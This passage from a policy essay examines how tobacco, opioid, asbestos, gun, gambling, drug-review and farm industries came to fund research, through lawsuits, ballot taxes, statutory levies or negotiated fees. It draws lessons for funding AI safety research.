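| The same case with incriminating documents | 0.40 | $100bn | $2bn | 0.8 | $42bn | $210bn |
| Weak case with twice the damages | 0.05 | $200bn | $2bn | 0.8 | $12bn | $60bn |
| Incriminating documents, but no way to raise prices | 0.40 | $100bn | $2bn | 0 | $42bn | $42bn |
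| Legal immunity and quick dismissal | 0 | $100bn | $0.1bn | 0.8 | $0.1bn | $0.5bn |

A company would pay $210 billion to avoid damages of $100 billion because the two payments affect prices differently. Viscusi and Hersch (2009) explain in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* that damages for past conduct are a fixed cost, which companies in a competitive market cannot add to the price of what they sell now. But a settlement that charges every company for each pack it sells works like a tax, and customers pay most of it.

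Evidence of harm mainly raises the damages, D, because it shows how many people the product injured and what their treatment cost. Internal documents mainly raise the chance of losing, p, because they show what the company knew and concealed. In the invented example, each extra percentage point on the chance of losing adds $5 billion to the most the company would agree to pay. If that chance stayed at 5 percent, damages would have to reach $800 billion before the company would agree to pay $210 billion. A plaintiff with a weak case therefore gains more from incriminating documents than from another study of the injuries.

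The two kinds of evidence overlap in practice. Better science can raise p by proving that the product caused the injuries, and documents can raise D if a jury awards punitive damages. Publicity about harm can lower p when customers sue, because the companies can argue that the customers knew the risk, as tobacco companies did when smokers sued.

By 1997 investors seem to have expected tobacco companies to lose a great deal of money to lawsuits. Bulow and Klemperer calculate that on 31 March that year the debt and shares of RJR Nabisco, the parent of R.J. Reynolds, were worth $15.4 billion. Its stake in the Nabisco food business accounted for $8.7 billion of this and its foreign cigarette business for about $5.7 billion. That left about $1 billion for an American cigarette business that made $1.5 billion in operating profit that year. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the national deal of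 June 1997 would have cost the tobacco companies perhaps 40 percent of what they would have been worth without any lawsuits. That was a good bargain for the companies, given that investors had written off nearly all the value of RJR Nabisco's American cigarette business.

Other factors besides the leaked documents had also raised p. In 1994 Florida's legislature changed the law so that cigarette companies could not use smokers' acceptance of the risk as a defence when the state sued, and so that the state could prove causation and damages statistically. Derthick reports that the change passed without debate, attached to an obscure bill in the last week of the session. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers polled potential jurors and found that a jury would probably side with the companies. They repeated the poll without the respondents who disliked all lawsuits and got the same answer. They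 then filed in a court with no jury. Some of the pressure on tobacco companies thus came from a legislature and from the choice of court, which makes it harder to treat lawsuits and legislation as separate routes to the money.

The harm to smokers was beyond dispute, but the size of D also depended on which consequences of smoking the court agreed to count. Viscusi had estimated that the savings from smokers' early deaths outweighed the costs of smoking by 32 cents a pack in 1995 dollars, which would mean the states had lost nothing. Mississippi called this argument "ghoulish", and shortly before the trial the judge barred the companies from using it.

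The formula leaves out the effect of a settlement on later claims. A company that pays one plaintiff may attract a hundred more, so it can be rational to spend more on lawyers than a case is worth. Cigarette companies did this for decades. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, did the same. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) cites a report that Purdue spent about $400 million defeating OxyContin suits between 2001 and 2006. A company has more reason to settle when one agreement can end most of the claims against it, as the 1998 agreement did for claims by the states. Fear of bankruptcy can also lead a company to settle, because managers may pay more than the average cost of fighting to avoid a small chance of ruin.

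### Smokers paid most of the bill

The pass-through rate, t, matters as much as any evidence. Bulow and Klemperer's analysis of the 1997 deal shows how large it can be. The deal would eventually have added 62 cents to a pack that cost about $2, a rise of 31 percent. Estimates at the time implied that a 10 percent price rise cut sales by about 4 percent, so sales would have fallen by about 12 percent. If the companies still made about 33 cents on each pack, their annual profits of about $8 billion would have fallen by $1 billion, while the payments would have raised about $13 billion a year. The companies would have lost about 8 cents in profit for each dollar they handed over, so t would have been about 0.92.

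This was possible only because all the main companies would pay together. A company that raised its price alone would have lost customers to the others. The 1997 deal therefore included terms to stop new companies from undercutting those that signed, and the states passed laws to do the same after 1998. Even a cigarette maker that had never deceived anyone had to set money aside for every pack it sold. Liggett, a small company that had broken with the others, would have been exempt under the 1997 deal. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the exemption would have been worth more than $400 million a year in pretax profit to Liggett, whose market value before the settlement was about $100 million. An AI levy that exempted some developers could give them a similar advantage and make it harder for the companies that had to pay to raise their prices.

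The cigarette makers may even have profited from the 1998 agreement. Bulow later said that it let them raise prices by about $2 a carton more than taxes and settlement payments had cost them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). If so, they had a reason to settle whether or not they expected to lose in court. To that extent, tobacco supports the view that industries pay when they get something in return, which in this case included protection from competitors.

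### The formula does not explain the earmark

The formula limits the total payment but gives no reason to reserve part of it for research. A company paying $10 billion loses the same amount whether the money goes to universities or to road repairs. It may prefer road repairs, since research on its product could help the next plaintiff. Whether a settlement funds research therefore depends mainly on what the plaintiffs ask for. Private lawyers whose fee is a share of the total have no particular reason to care how the rest is divided.

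Most public health groups refused to join the talks that led to the 1997 deal, arguing that "there's no negotiating with killers". The attorneys general who negotiated the 1998 agreement then left the states free to spend their payments as they wished. Engstrom and Rabin report that New York spent $700,000 on a sprinkler system for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave tobacco farmers $42 million for modernisation and marketing. States spent only a small share of the money on tobacco control, and little of that went to research. Illinois, which Viscusi and Hersch describe as relatively ambitious, set aside $1 million for tobacco control research in its 2004 budget.

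Engstrom and Rabin advise future plaintiffs to write limits on spending into the settlement. They also mention the argument that the states had some claim to spend the settlement money on parks, roads and libraries, because for years they had paid for smokers' medical care with money that could have gone to those things. The same reasoning applies to any suit for costs that a government has already paid. A government that sues for money to deal with a continuing problem has a stronger case for an earmark, because research can be part of the remedy.

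Tobacco plaintiffs did better at getting information for researchers. Engstrom and Rabin cite an estimate that the online archive of industry documents had contributed to 1,059 scientific papers, news reports, documentaries and government publications by about 2019.

### Taxation and regulation by lawsuit

Many scholars object to making policy through lawsuits, even if it produces money. Viscusi and Hersch regard the 1998 agreement as the equivalent of a tax of about 33 cents a pack that no legislature approved, combined with national regulations that skipped the usual rule-making process. They find that bargaining power influenced how the money was divided. Washington State, whose attorney general led the negotiations, received about 40 percent more than its share of smoking-related medical costs justified. Alabama had refused to sue, partly because its lawyers thought only a legislature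 should raise taxes, but it still received 8 percent more than its share.

The agreement also gave states a reason to protect the industry. Between 2000 and 2005 the 46 states received $52.6 billion, of which $16 billion came from selling bonds backed by future payments. In 2003, when a $10.2 billion verdict in Illinois threatened Philip Morris's ability to make its next payment, the bonds lost a fifth of their value and California cancelled a planned bond sale. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. A research levy based on an industry's sales carries a similar risk, because the research body it funds would have an interest in those sales continuing.

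Derthick objects more fundamentally that the attorneys general used the courts to threaten tobacco companies, without letting judges and juries decide the cases. Many of the suits were weak, and judges in Indiana and Idaho dismissed their states' suits before the national settlement. Legislatures answered to voters and had helped to cut the adult smoking rate by roughly half since the mid-1960s. Derthick accepts that legislation was slow, uneven between states and poor at keeping cigarettes from children, but considers it more legitimate than the lawsuits.

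Peter Jacobson and Kenneth Warner took a more moderate position in a 1999 article on tobacco litigation. They thought politics was usually the more direct way to reach public health goals, but that lawsuits could sometimes start a national debate and move a problem up the agenda. Engstrom and Rabin develop a similar idea into what they call a "catalyst" theory, in which lawsuits encourage regulation instead of replacing it. They note that the state tobacco suits coincided with higher cigarette taxes, new limits on where people could smoke, and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes.

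The state suits may have prompted some of this activity, but some of it began too early for them to have caused it. Engstrom and Rabin's count of 38 states that enacted substantial tax increases covers 1988 to 1998, and no state sued until 1994. More likely, declining tolerance of smoking encouraged both the laws and the suits. If so, a levy that comes after a lawsuit is weak evidence that the lawsuit produced it.

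### Asbestos trusts

Lawsuits are not always enough to produce research money. Some other products killed many people and led to large payments, but did not produce research funding. These exceptions matter to anyone who plans to wait for lawsuits against AI companies and expects research funding to follow.

Asbestos met both of the argument's conditions before tobacco met the second. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported that American insulation workers had died of lung cancer at about seven times the expected rate. A federal appeals court upheld a worker's claim against asbestos manufacturers in 1973. A few years later, lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which asbestos executives had discussed keeping information about the danger from being published. The largest producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

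In 1994, Congress added a procedure to bankruptcy law for companies facing asbestos claims. A company puts money and shares into a trust, and in return a court directs all present and future asbestos claims to the trust instead of the company. The Government Accountability Office counted 60 trusts in 2011 and found that they had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims.

The statute requires a trust to use its assets or income to pay claims and has no provision for research. The plaintiffs were sick workers and their families, and there was too little money to compensate them fully. Manville's trust ran into trouble soon after it opened and later paid most claimants a tenth or less of the scheduled value of their claims, so any money for research would have reduced their compensation. Most of the companies had stopped selling asbestos, so they also had little prospect of passing the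 cost on to customers. No government or other party was bargaining for people who might benefit from better treatment in the future.

### Opioid settlements

Engstrom and Rabin count nearly 450,000 American deaths from opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2018, though many involved heroin or illegally made fentanyl rather than prescribed painkillers. Patients sued first and mostly lost, as smokers had. More than 2,700 states, local governments, tribes and hospitals then sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. In *How Governments Spent Opioid Settlement Money*, KFF Health News expects the companies to pay more than $50 billion over nearly two decades.

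The negotiators seem to have learned from tobacco that states would spend unrestricted money on other things. The national opioid settlements come with a list of approved uses, most of them for treating or preventing addiction. The *Non-Exhaustive List of Qualifying Opioid Remediation* (National Opioid Settlement, 2026) also lets states fund research, such as studies of non-opioid treatment for chronic pain, fentanyl test strips or their own programmes. But it reserves no share for research, so a state can comply without funding any. It is also looser than an earlier list for drug distributors, published by the Office of the Maine Attorney General, which has states give priority to a set of core strategies. The 2026 list only permits them to.

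Research has competed poorly with treatment for money. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2025) breaks down about $2.2 billion of spending by purpose and lists data collection and research after treatment for prisoners, which received 3 percent, or $65.8 million. The list appears to run from largest to smallest, so data collection and research probably received no more than that. KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025) puts the collection of addiction data and evaluations of the settlement spending in the same category as research on new treatments, so not all the money in that category goes to research in the ordinary sense.

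The opioid settlements lacked an earmark for research. One percent of the $50 billion would have been $500 million, more than the flight attendants' and Minnesota tobacco settlements together reserved for research. The governments suing had overdose patients to treat and budgets to repair, and they already knew that naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, saves lives. Plaintiffs in AI lawsuits might value research more, because the remedies for AI harms are much less certain.

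An opioid plaintiff could get settlement money earmarked for research by asking for it, as Oklahoma did. In March 2019 Purdue settled with the state for $270 million, most of it for an addiction research and treatment centre at Oklahoma State University. State legislators objected that the attorney general had bypassed them, and that year they passed a law sending future settlement money to the state treasury. The state won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson at trial, but Oklahoma's supreme court overturned it by five votes to one in November 2021 (Malcolm 2021, *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis*). As with tobacco, the research money came from a company that settled before the courts had finally ruled on the state's legal theory.

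### Firearms and the 2005 liability shield

Guns killed about 30,000 people a year in the United States in the early 2000s, more than half of them by suicide. The tobacco settlement inspired lawsuits against gun makers. Derthick counts 39 municipalities and one state that sued from the autumn of 1998, seeking damages and changes in how companies sold guns. Two years later, judges had dismissed the suits by Chicago, Cincinnati, Miami and Bridgeport, while those by Boston, Cleveland and 12 California cities and counties had reached discovery.

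In March 2000 the gun manufacturer Smith & Wesson agreed to spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on developing guns that only an authorised user could fire, as part of a deal with the Clinton administration and several local governments. The company would have run this work itself, so it would have been compelled spending on product development rather than independent research. Gun owners boycotted the company, other manufacturers refused to sign, and the deal never took full effect.

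In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It also applied to pending cases. It still allows some claims, including those over defective guns and those against sellers who knowingly break sales or marketing laws. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception, and in 2022 the insurers of the bankrupt manufacturer Remington paid them $73 million in compensation. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred a suit by the Mexican government against American gun companies.

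Gun plaintiffs could not credibly threaten manufacturers with large losses. The shield law cut p to almost nothing for most claims, and by letting judges dismiss them early, it also cut the legal costs that might have made a company settle. The deaths continued but no longer had much effect on what a manufacturer would pay. Many of the cities' suits might have failed anyway, since courts had already dismissed several, so the law does not fully explain the absence of research money.

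Heavy legal exposure may press an industry to pay, as the pessimistic argument assumes, but it also gives the industry a reason to ask Congress for protection. In 1997 the cigarette companies offered a large research fund in return for limits on their liability. Gun makers obtained wider protection in 2005 and paid nothing for it. Research advocates who are counting on lawsuits therefore also need Congress to refuse immunity or to demand research funding in exchange for it.

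## Research levies won without lawsuits: California in 1988 and Britain in 2025

In September 1987 cigarette companies obtained a liability shield from the California legislature, 18 years before Congress gave one to gun makers. The shield did not exempt the cigarette companies from paying for research. In November 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserve 5 percent of the new money for research on tobacco-related disease. The vote came more than five years before Mississippi brought the first state suit.

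Britain has also imposed a levy, on its gambling industry. Almost every licensed operator has had to pay it since April 2025, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. California and Britain are the strongest evidence that voters and legislatures can impose a research levy without the courts. They don't show that a levy can be imposed before a product causes harm, because tobacco and gambling had both injured people for years before anyone had to pay.

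### Why California's campaigners went to the ballot

California had last raised its cigarette tax in 1967, to ten cents a pack. The tobacco industry defeated the next 37 bills to raise it, according to Glantz and Balbach's *Tobacco War* (2000). By 1986 every other state except Virginia had raised its tax at least once. The book is partly a participant's history, since Glantz was a prominent anti-smoking campaigner, but he stayed out of the 1988 campaign because he expected it to lose.

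The idea came from Gerald Meral, an environmental lobbyist who wanted a tax of five cents a pack to fund environmental programmes. Curt Mekemson of the American Lung Association agreed to help but wanted a larger tax, with much of the money spent on preventing smoking. They took the plan to Lloyd Connelly, a state assembly member. Connelly thought a bill was hopeless and would join only if the groups were willing to take the plan to the voters. California lets citizens put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures.

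The campaigners tried the legislature first anyway, partly to show the public that it would refuse. Connelly's proposal of February 1987 would have raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserved 15 percent of the proceeds for research. A poll for the campaigners had just found that 73 percent of respondents favoured an increase of that size. When the proposal reached the assembly's tax committee in May, seven of the 16 members turned up, two short of a quorum, and nobody seconded the motion. Olson's theory of collective action predicts this outcome.

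Research's share of the revenue shrank as the campaigners sought money for the ballot campaign. An earlier amendment to the state constitution limited how fast state spending could grow, so the measure had to amend the constitution as well, which required almost 600,000 valid signatures. The campaigners turned for funding to the state's hospitals and to the California Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, both of which wanted more money for medical care. The doctors' lobby proposed dropping research altogether. The lung association refused, and the final text gave research 5 percent, in a separate account so that legislators would find it harder to cut. Medical care received 45 percent, health education 20 percent and the environment 5 percent. The legislature could divide the remaining 25 percent among the same purposes.

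The hospitals then delivered money and signatures. The campaign's director, Jack Nicholl, later said that appeals to other medical businesses had failed completely, and that the only reliable backers were organisations whose interests were written into the text. Medical groups supplied 40 percent of the campaign's funds. In Yandle and colleagues' theory, the hospitals were the bootleggers. Research had no rich constituency of its own, so it depended on an alliance with people who wanted the money for something else.

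### A tax on companies that smokers could not sue

The liability shield came out of a dinner in September 1987, when the speaker of the assembly invited lobbyists for doctors, insurers and trial lawyers to a Sacramento restaurant to end a long fight over the state's injury law. Tobacco lobbyists joined them, and someone wrote the terms on a napkin. The legislature passed the resulting bill within days.

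The bill protected makers of products that consumers know to be unsafe, and it named tobacco, sugar, alcohol, butter and castor oil. The California Supreme Court held in *Myers v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc* (2002) that this immunity covered the tobacco companies' conduct from the start of 1988 to the end of 1997. Although smokers could still sue over manufacturing defects or broken express promises, a lower court had described the immunity as "nearly complete". The legislature later declared that the law had never applied to public bodies suing for the cost of treating smokers, but in 1988 no state had yet brought such a suit.

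Most Californian smokers therefore had almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against the tobacco companies when the state voted on the tax. The companies could still lose elsewhere, as they did that year in Rose Cipollone's case, but the award was too small to threaten their earnings. Unlike a settlement, the California tax would not have released them from any claim.

The political fight over malpractice liability weakened the campaign for the tax. The doctors' lobby cared most about keeping the state's limits on malpractice suits and expected to need its money for that fight. Glantz and Balbach quote a tobacco lobbying firm's report that describes using this priority "to our great advantage" to keep the doctors out of the tax campaign. The doctors' lobby had promised substantial help, but in June 1988 its council formally decided to give no more money.

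### The vote and the research programme

The tobacco industry spent $21.4 million against the measure, known as Proposition 99, and its supporters spent $1.6 million. The industry's most effective advertisement showed a police officer warning that a higher tax would bring smuggling and violent crime. Support fell from 72 percent in August to 58 percent in September. The state's attorney general then reported that smuggling was negligible even in states with high tobacco taxes. Campaigners also found that the officer had a desk job and had played a murderer in a Hollywood film. The industry withdrew the advertisement after television news showed clips from the film. The campaigners also obtained about $1.5 million worth of free airtime under a federal rule that required broadcasters to present both sides of a controversy.

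Six days before the vote, the state health department estimated that smoking had cost California $7.1 billion in 1985 through medical bills, early deaths and lost work. The measure passed by 5,607,387 votes to 4,032,644, according to the official record, *Cigarette and Tobacco Tax. Benefit Fund. Initiative Constitutional Amendment and Statute* (1988). A tobacco distributor sued to overturn the result, arguing among other things that only the legislature could raise taxes. The state's supreme court unanimously rejected the claim in 1991.

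A 1989 law created the Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program and put the University of California in charge of it. California's *Health and Safety Code section 104500* requires open competition for grants, regardless of the applicant's institution, and expert review modelled on that of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. Neither the tobacco companies nor the medical lobbies choose the projects.

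The tax raised about $600 million in its first full year, which made the research share about $30 million. The Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program's *Annual Report 2001* (2001) puts the programme's share of revenue at $26.9 million in 1990–91 and $20.2 million ten years later. By 2001 the programme had made 904 grants worth $287 million, on subjects including lung cancer, nicotine dependence and tobacco policy. Monardi, Balbach and colleagues (1996), in *Shifting Allegiances*, calculate that of the $195 million meant for research by mid-1996, the governor and legislature had diverted $59 million to medical services, though judges twice ruled such diversions illegal in 1995.

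These sums came from California alone, which a tobacco executive said in 1987 accounted for 9.7 percent of American cigarette sales. A national tax at the same rate, with the same share going to research, would have raised roughly $280 million a year for research in 1990–91. That is more than the flight attendants' and Minnesota settlements together provided in any year.

The programme's income falls as people smoke less, which the California Legislature calls "a sign of success, not a matter of concern." In 2016 voters more than replaced the lost money by adding another $2 a pack in tax through Proposition 56. The University of California's *Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program Report to the Legislature 2025* (2025) lists income of $255 million over the five years to June 2025. The 1988 tax supplied $46 million of this and the 2016 tax $207 million. Only $2 million, less than 1 percent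 of the total, came from a lawsuit, through the state's settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul.

### Britain's reserve power and its voluntary predecessor

Section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005 let British ministers charge licensed gambling operators a levy through regulations, which need Parliament's approval but not a new act. Ministers didn't use this power for almost two decades.

During that time the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, made operators contribute to research, education and treatment as a condition of their licences. But according to the Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy*, the amounts were voluntary. An operator could comply by giving a trivial sum and could choose which approved organisation received it. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and research. The rule did not compel research funding, because it set no minimum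 payment and reserved nothing for research.

For years gambling operators gave little. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2025), Parliament's official record, the Bishop of St Albans complained that they had contributed barely 0.1 percent of their gross gambling yield to treatment. Gross gambling yield is roughly what operators keep from bets after paying out winnings. In 2019 the five largest companies promised to raise their contributions to 1 percent by 2023. Lord Foster, who chairs a group of peers campaigning for gambling reform, said that by the time of the debate voluntary payments roughly equalled the £100 million a year that ministers expected from a compulsory levy.

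Ministers therefore had to justify a compulsory levy on grounds other than the total raised. Baroness Twycross, the gambling minister, argued that every operator should pay a fair share and that public bodies should decide how to spend the money. Under the voluntary system, some operators had left the cost to others, and the charities had depended on companies that could stop giving.

Both main parties supported the levy in principle. A Conservative government began a review of gambling law in 2020, proposed the levy in 2023 and consulted on it that autumn. Labour won the 2024 election and confirmed the levy in November, with lower rates for some operators. The UK government made *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) on 25 February, and they came into force on 6 April. Operators that don't pay risk losing their licences.

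The government set higher rates for products it considers more harmful. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators and gambling software companies pay 1.1 percent of the previous year's gross gambling yield. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, while bingo halls, arcades for adults and bookmakers at racecourses pay 0.2 percent. Family arcades and pool betting pay 0.1 percent. The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under a separate law and makes its own contributions.

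Ministers had expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, and it raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half of the money is for treatment, 30 percent is for prevention, and a fifth, about £24 million, is for research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national agency that distributes public research grants, and the Gambling Commission gets a small part. UKRI's largest early commitment was £10 million for a centre to coordinate gambling research. In December 2025 ministers expected the centre to open the following April, according to a written statement in Hansard (2025). The levy produced money on schedule in its first year, but it was too early for much research.

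### How strong the evidence of gambling harm was

Ministers gave no single agreed figure for the harm. In the Lords, Twycross spoke of financial, emotional and mental health damage. She gave figures mainly for online slot games, for which Parliament was also considering new stake limits. Operators' yield from those games had grown by 61 percent in five years.

The bishop, who supported a tougher levy, said that more than 400 people a year might be killing themselves over gambling, but called the figure "debateable". Another peer who supported a tougher levy put it at almost 500. In 2023, government health officials had linked between 117 and 496 suicides a year in England to problem gambling, so both figures were towards the top of a wide range. Such a link doesn't establish that gambling caused each death, since debt, depression and gambling problems often occur together.

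The number of people affected was just as uncertain. For years official surveys had found that about 0.5 percent of adults had a serious gambling problem, but a newer survey put the figure at 2.5 percent. Lord Browne, who wanted a higher levy, took this as proof that the problem was much larger than previously thought, and argued that an existing estimate of its annual cost should rise from £1.4 billion to almost £5 billion. But the newer survey used a different method, and his argument holds only if the extra people it counted suffer about as much as those counted in the older surveys. Lord Watts, who supported the levy, wanted more rigorous scrutiny of the evidence and said that researchers had struggled to get data. He hoped the levy would help pay for better studies.

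The dispute was over how much harm gambling does, and nobody in the debate denied that it ruins some lives. British gambling probably meets the harm condition, since health officials had linked it to suicides. But even by the highest official estimate, England's gambling suicide rate per head of population is less than a hundredth of the American death rate from smoking when the states sued. If gambling counts as seriously harmful, an industry can face a research levy when its product kills far fewer people than cigarettes do.

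Litigation seems to have played no part in the decision. Ministers did not mention lawsuits in their opening speeches in either house. Shortly before the Lords debate, the High Court had ruled that Sky Betting and Gaming acted unlawfully when it sent more than 1,300 marketing emails to a problem gambler, and the bishop cited the ruling as an example of the industry's behaviour. But the ruling concerned one customer, and by then the government had already consulted, announced its decision and put the draft regulations before Parliament.

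### Researchers' complaints about the first grants

The companies' influence over research remained in dispute after they were made to pay for it. In June 2025, UKRI announced a competition to run the new research centre. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that the terms required applicants to form partnerships outside universities and listed industry as one possible kind of partner. Will Prochaska, who directs a campaign against gambling advertising, said the gambling industry could have written the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy. He objected particularly to studies of why certain individuals are vulnerable, which the industry has long been comfortable with, because they direct attention away from its products and marketing.

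UKRI revised the call seven times in less than two months. It said that "industry" meant commercial organisations in general and that nobody had to work with gambling companies. It said it would allow such contact only for limited periods and when the research required it. It also promised studies of both individual and wider causes. Prochaska welcomed the clarification but thought it still left room for organisations that gambling companies fund.

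After years of voluntary funding, researchers disagreed about who should be eligible for independent grants. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said that in fields that had relied on an industry's money, researchers who took it should usually have to wait five years before applying. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that banning people GambleAware had funded would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain. GambleAware's defenders dispute that the industry controlled it. Baroness Armstrong, a former trustee, told the Lords that she could not recall meeting anyone from the industry since 2005.

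These complaints show a drawback of relying on voluntary money for so long. By the time the levy arrived, most of the people qualified to spend it had built their careers on the voluntary system. The complaints do not show that gambling companies chose the projects, and UKRI's changes suggest that outside pressure worked.

### Replies on behalf of the pessimistic argument

Both industries were easy targets because their products were widely known to do harm, so neither case counts against the harm condition. California voted 24 years after the Surgeon General's report, and Britain acted after years of official concern about gambling. But if known harm and public hostility were enough to produce these levies, lawsuits were not necessary.

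Existing taxes and licences also made the charges easier to collect. California already taxed cigarettes, so Proposition 99 raised a tax that distributors were used to paying. Britain already licensed gambling operators and could threaten to close those that didn't pay. A government charging an unlicensed industry would first have to define who belonged to it and what to measure. That is a serious practical obstacle, but legislation can remove it, and a court case would not. Neither the cigarette industry nor the gambling industry had to lose in court before governments taxed or licensed it, so the usefulness of existing taxes and licences doesn't show that lawsuits must come first.

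The best reply is that cigarette companies may not really have paid. The economics of the 1998 settlement also apply to a tax, so smokers probably paid most of the 25 cents. California's levy could then be an example of charging an industry's customers more than of charging the industry itself.

The companies behaved as if the tax would cost them money. Monardi and colleagues estimate that by mid-1995 the tax and the education campaign it funded had cut Californian cigarette sales by 2.1 billion packs, worth $2.9 billion in revenue before tax. That is about $450 million a year, which explains why the industry spent $21.4 million trying to prevent the tax. After the vote, R.J. Reynolds promoted its cheaper brands, and Philip Morris planned coupons and free lighters to keep its customers. Such discounts mean the manufacturers absorbed some of the tax.

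Smokers also paid most of the cost of the tobacco settlements. If money that ultimately comes from customers doesn't count as industry funding, the settlements don't count either, and the pessimistic argument loses its main example. British gambling companies may pass on some of their levy through worse odds or smaller bonuses, though there has been little time to measure this.

A defender could also object that the British levy mostly replaced money operators were already giving. £120 million is only about a fifth more than the voluntary total Foster described. It is also small beside the £3.6 billion that betting and gaming duties were expected to raise in 2024–25, a figure the Conservative spokesman cited in a Commons committee (Hansard, 2025). An industry has less reason to fight a charge that barely increases its costs, so Britain is weaker evidence than California that a legislature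 can overcome determined opposition. But the operators did lose control of the money, and according to the pessimistic argument, companies will defend that control until they face ruin in court.

### What remains of the liability condition

California's 1988 levy refutes the claim that an industry must always face legal liability before it can be made to fund research. Cigarette makers had to pay even though no state had sued them and most California smokers could not sue. Britain's 2025 levy is a weaker counterexample because the companies it covers had already been making voluntary payments.

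The weak reading allows exceptions that are rare, small or short-lived. Their size and duration can be compared with those of the tobacco settlements that reserved money for research.

| Source of the money | Reserved for research | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| California cigarette tax, 1988 | $26.9 million in 1990–91, $10.3 million in 2024–25 | Annual since 1989 |
| British gambling levy, 2025 | About £24 million in the first year | Annual since 2025 |
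| Flight attendants' settlement, 1997 | $300 million in total | Three years of payments |
| Minnesota settlement, 1998 | $100 million in total | Ten years of payments |

The flight attendants' settlement produced more per year than either levy, but its payments stopped after three years. California's tax has paid for research for more than 35 years, and by 2001 it had funded grants worth almost as much as that settlement. Research money won without lawsuits can therefore be large and long-lasting, as it has been in California. It is too early to judge how long the British levy will last.

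The evidence better supports the claim that such money is rare. California's legislature rejected 37 tobacco tax bills before voters approved a tax in 1988, and British ministers had the power to impose a levy for nearly 20 years before they used it. Americans cannot vote directly on federal laws, and about half the states don't let citizens put a law on the ballot. Even where they can, research tends to be the lowest priority. Massachusetts voters approved a tobacco tax in 1992, also before any state had sued, but the programme it created was mainly for tobacco control.

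California voters reserved money for research again in 2016, when they legalised cannabis for adults. *State funding for cannabis research* reports that the measure set aside $10 million a year for ten years for research at the state's public universities, and another $2 million a year for a research centre in San Diego. But the same vote gave cannabis sellers a legal market, so the funding is closer to an exchange than to a charge on an unwilling industry. The same study finds that five other states set up ways to fund cannabis research but had not allocated any money.

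Two clear cases are too few to show that research levies are common without lawsuits. But settlements that set aside money for research are also uncommon, so the rarity of levies is a poor reason to wait for litigation.

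## Industries that paid because they got something in return

American drug companies opposed every proposal to charge them for the government's review of new medicines until 1992, when they helped pass one into law. They did this without pressure from any court, because they wanted faster decisions and the fees would pay for the staff to make them.

The strongest case for early payment comes from industries that got something in return. In the bargaining formula for settlements, a company pays to avoid the expected cost of a trial, but it can also pay for other benefits. An industry has a reason to accept a charge that brings it something worth more than the charge, even if nobody has sued and its product has hurt nobody.

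Industry money is easier to get for research that helps companies produce more cheaply or sell more than for research that could justify a new rule, put off customers or help somebody sue. Much AI safety research could restrict the companies that pay for it, since evidence that a model is dangerous might delay its release. A levy that funds research on better wheat is therefore weaker evidence about AI than a fund that pays for studies of car exhaust.

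### Drug review fees

According to FDA's own history, the agency had doubted for at least three decades whether such fees were wise or workable. When it studied the fees again in 1983, it assumed the industry would oppose them as firmly as before.

The industry changed its mind because reviews were slow. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, says the average review took 27 months in 1992. The drug company Genentech's *A Revolutionary Partnership* credits a mass protest at the agency's offices in Rockville, Maryland, with making the case for reform. The protesters complained that patients were waiting too long for new drugs, not that approved drugs were injuring them.

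According to the biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO (2026), companies came to accept user fees on the condition that the fees were reasonable, all the money went into improving reviews, and the FDA committed to performance targets. Congress largely agreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and they had to add to its existing budget for that work. The agency now aims to decide standard applications in ten months and urgent ones in six. By 2012 the average review took 13.3 months.

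The 1992 law set revenue targets that rose from $36 million in 1993 to $84 million in 1997, and the fees now bring in more than $1 billion a year. They mainly pay officials to check studies that the companies have already run, and very little of the money funds independent research. BIO's *PDUFA* notes that some of it now supports monitoring drugs after approval. This monitoring can lead to warnings that reduce a company's sales, but the charge is still a regulatory fee rather than a research levy.

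The arrangement also gives the payers a regular chance to renegotiate. The law lapses unless Congress renews it every five years, and BIO's *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) gives 2027 as the next deadline. A Congressional Research Service report lists conflicts of interest among the concerns that arise when a regulator depends on the companies it regulates. A safety research fund on the same terms would let AI companies bargain every few years over what the fund studies.

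### Australian farm levies

If one farmer paid for research into a better wheat variety, every other wheat farmer could share the benefit. Olson's theory of collective action explains why farmers might accept compulsion to solve this problem. The Australian Department of Agriculture gives the same reason for its levy system, saying that most rural industries consist of many small producers who may not be able to fund research individually. According to a profile of one research body in LittleSis, a database of organisations and their connections, the levies begin at the industry's request.

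The Australian Parliament's *Rural Industries Research Act 1985* set up a framework for spending levies paid by rural producers, and one of its stated objects was to increase the industry's commercial returns. Australia now has 15 rural research and development corporations, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Research and development corporations*. Producers fund them through a levy on what they grow, sell or process, and the government adds public money.

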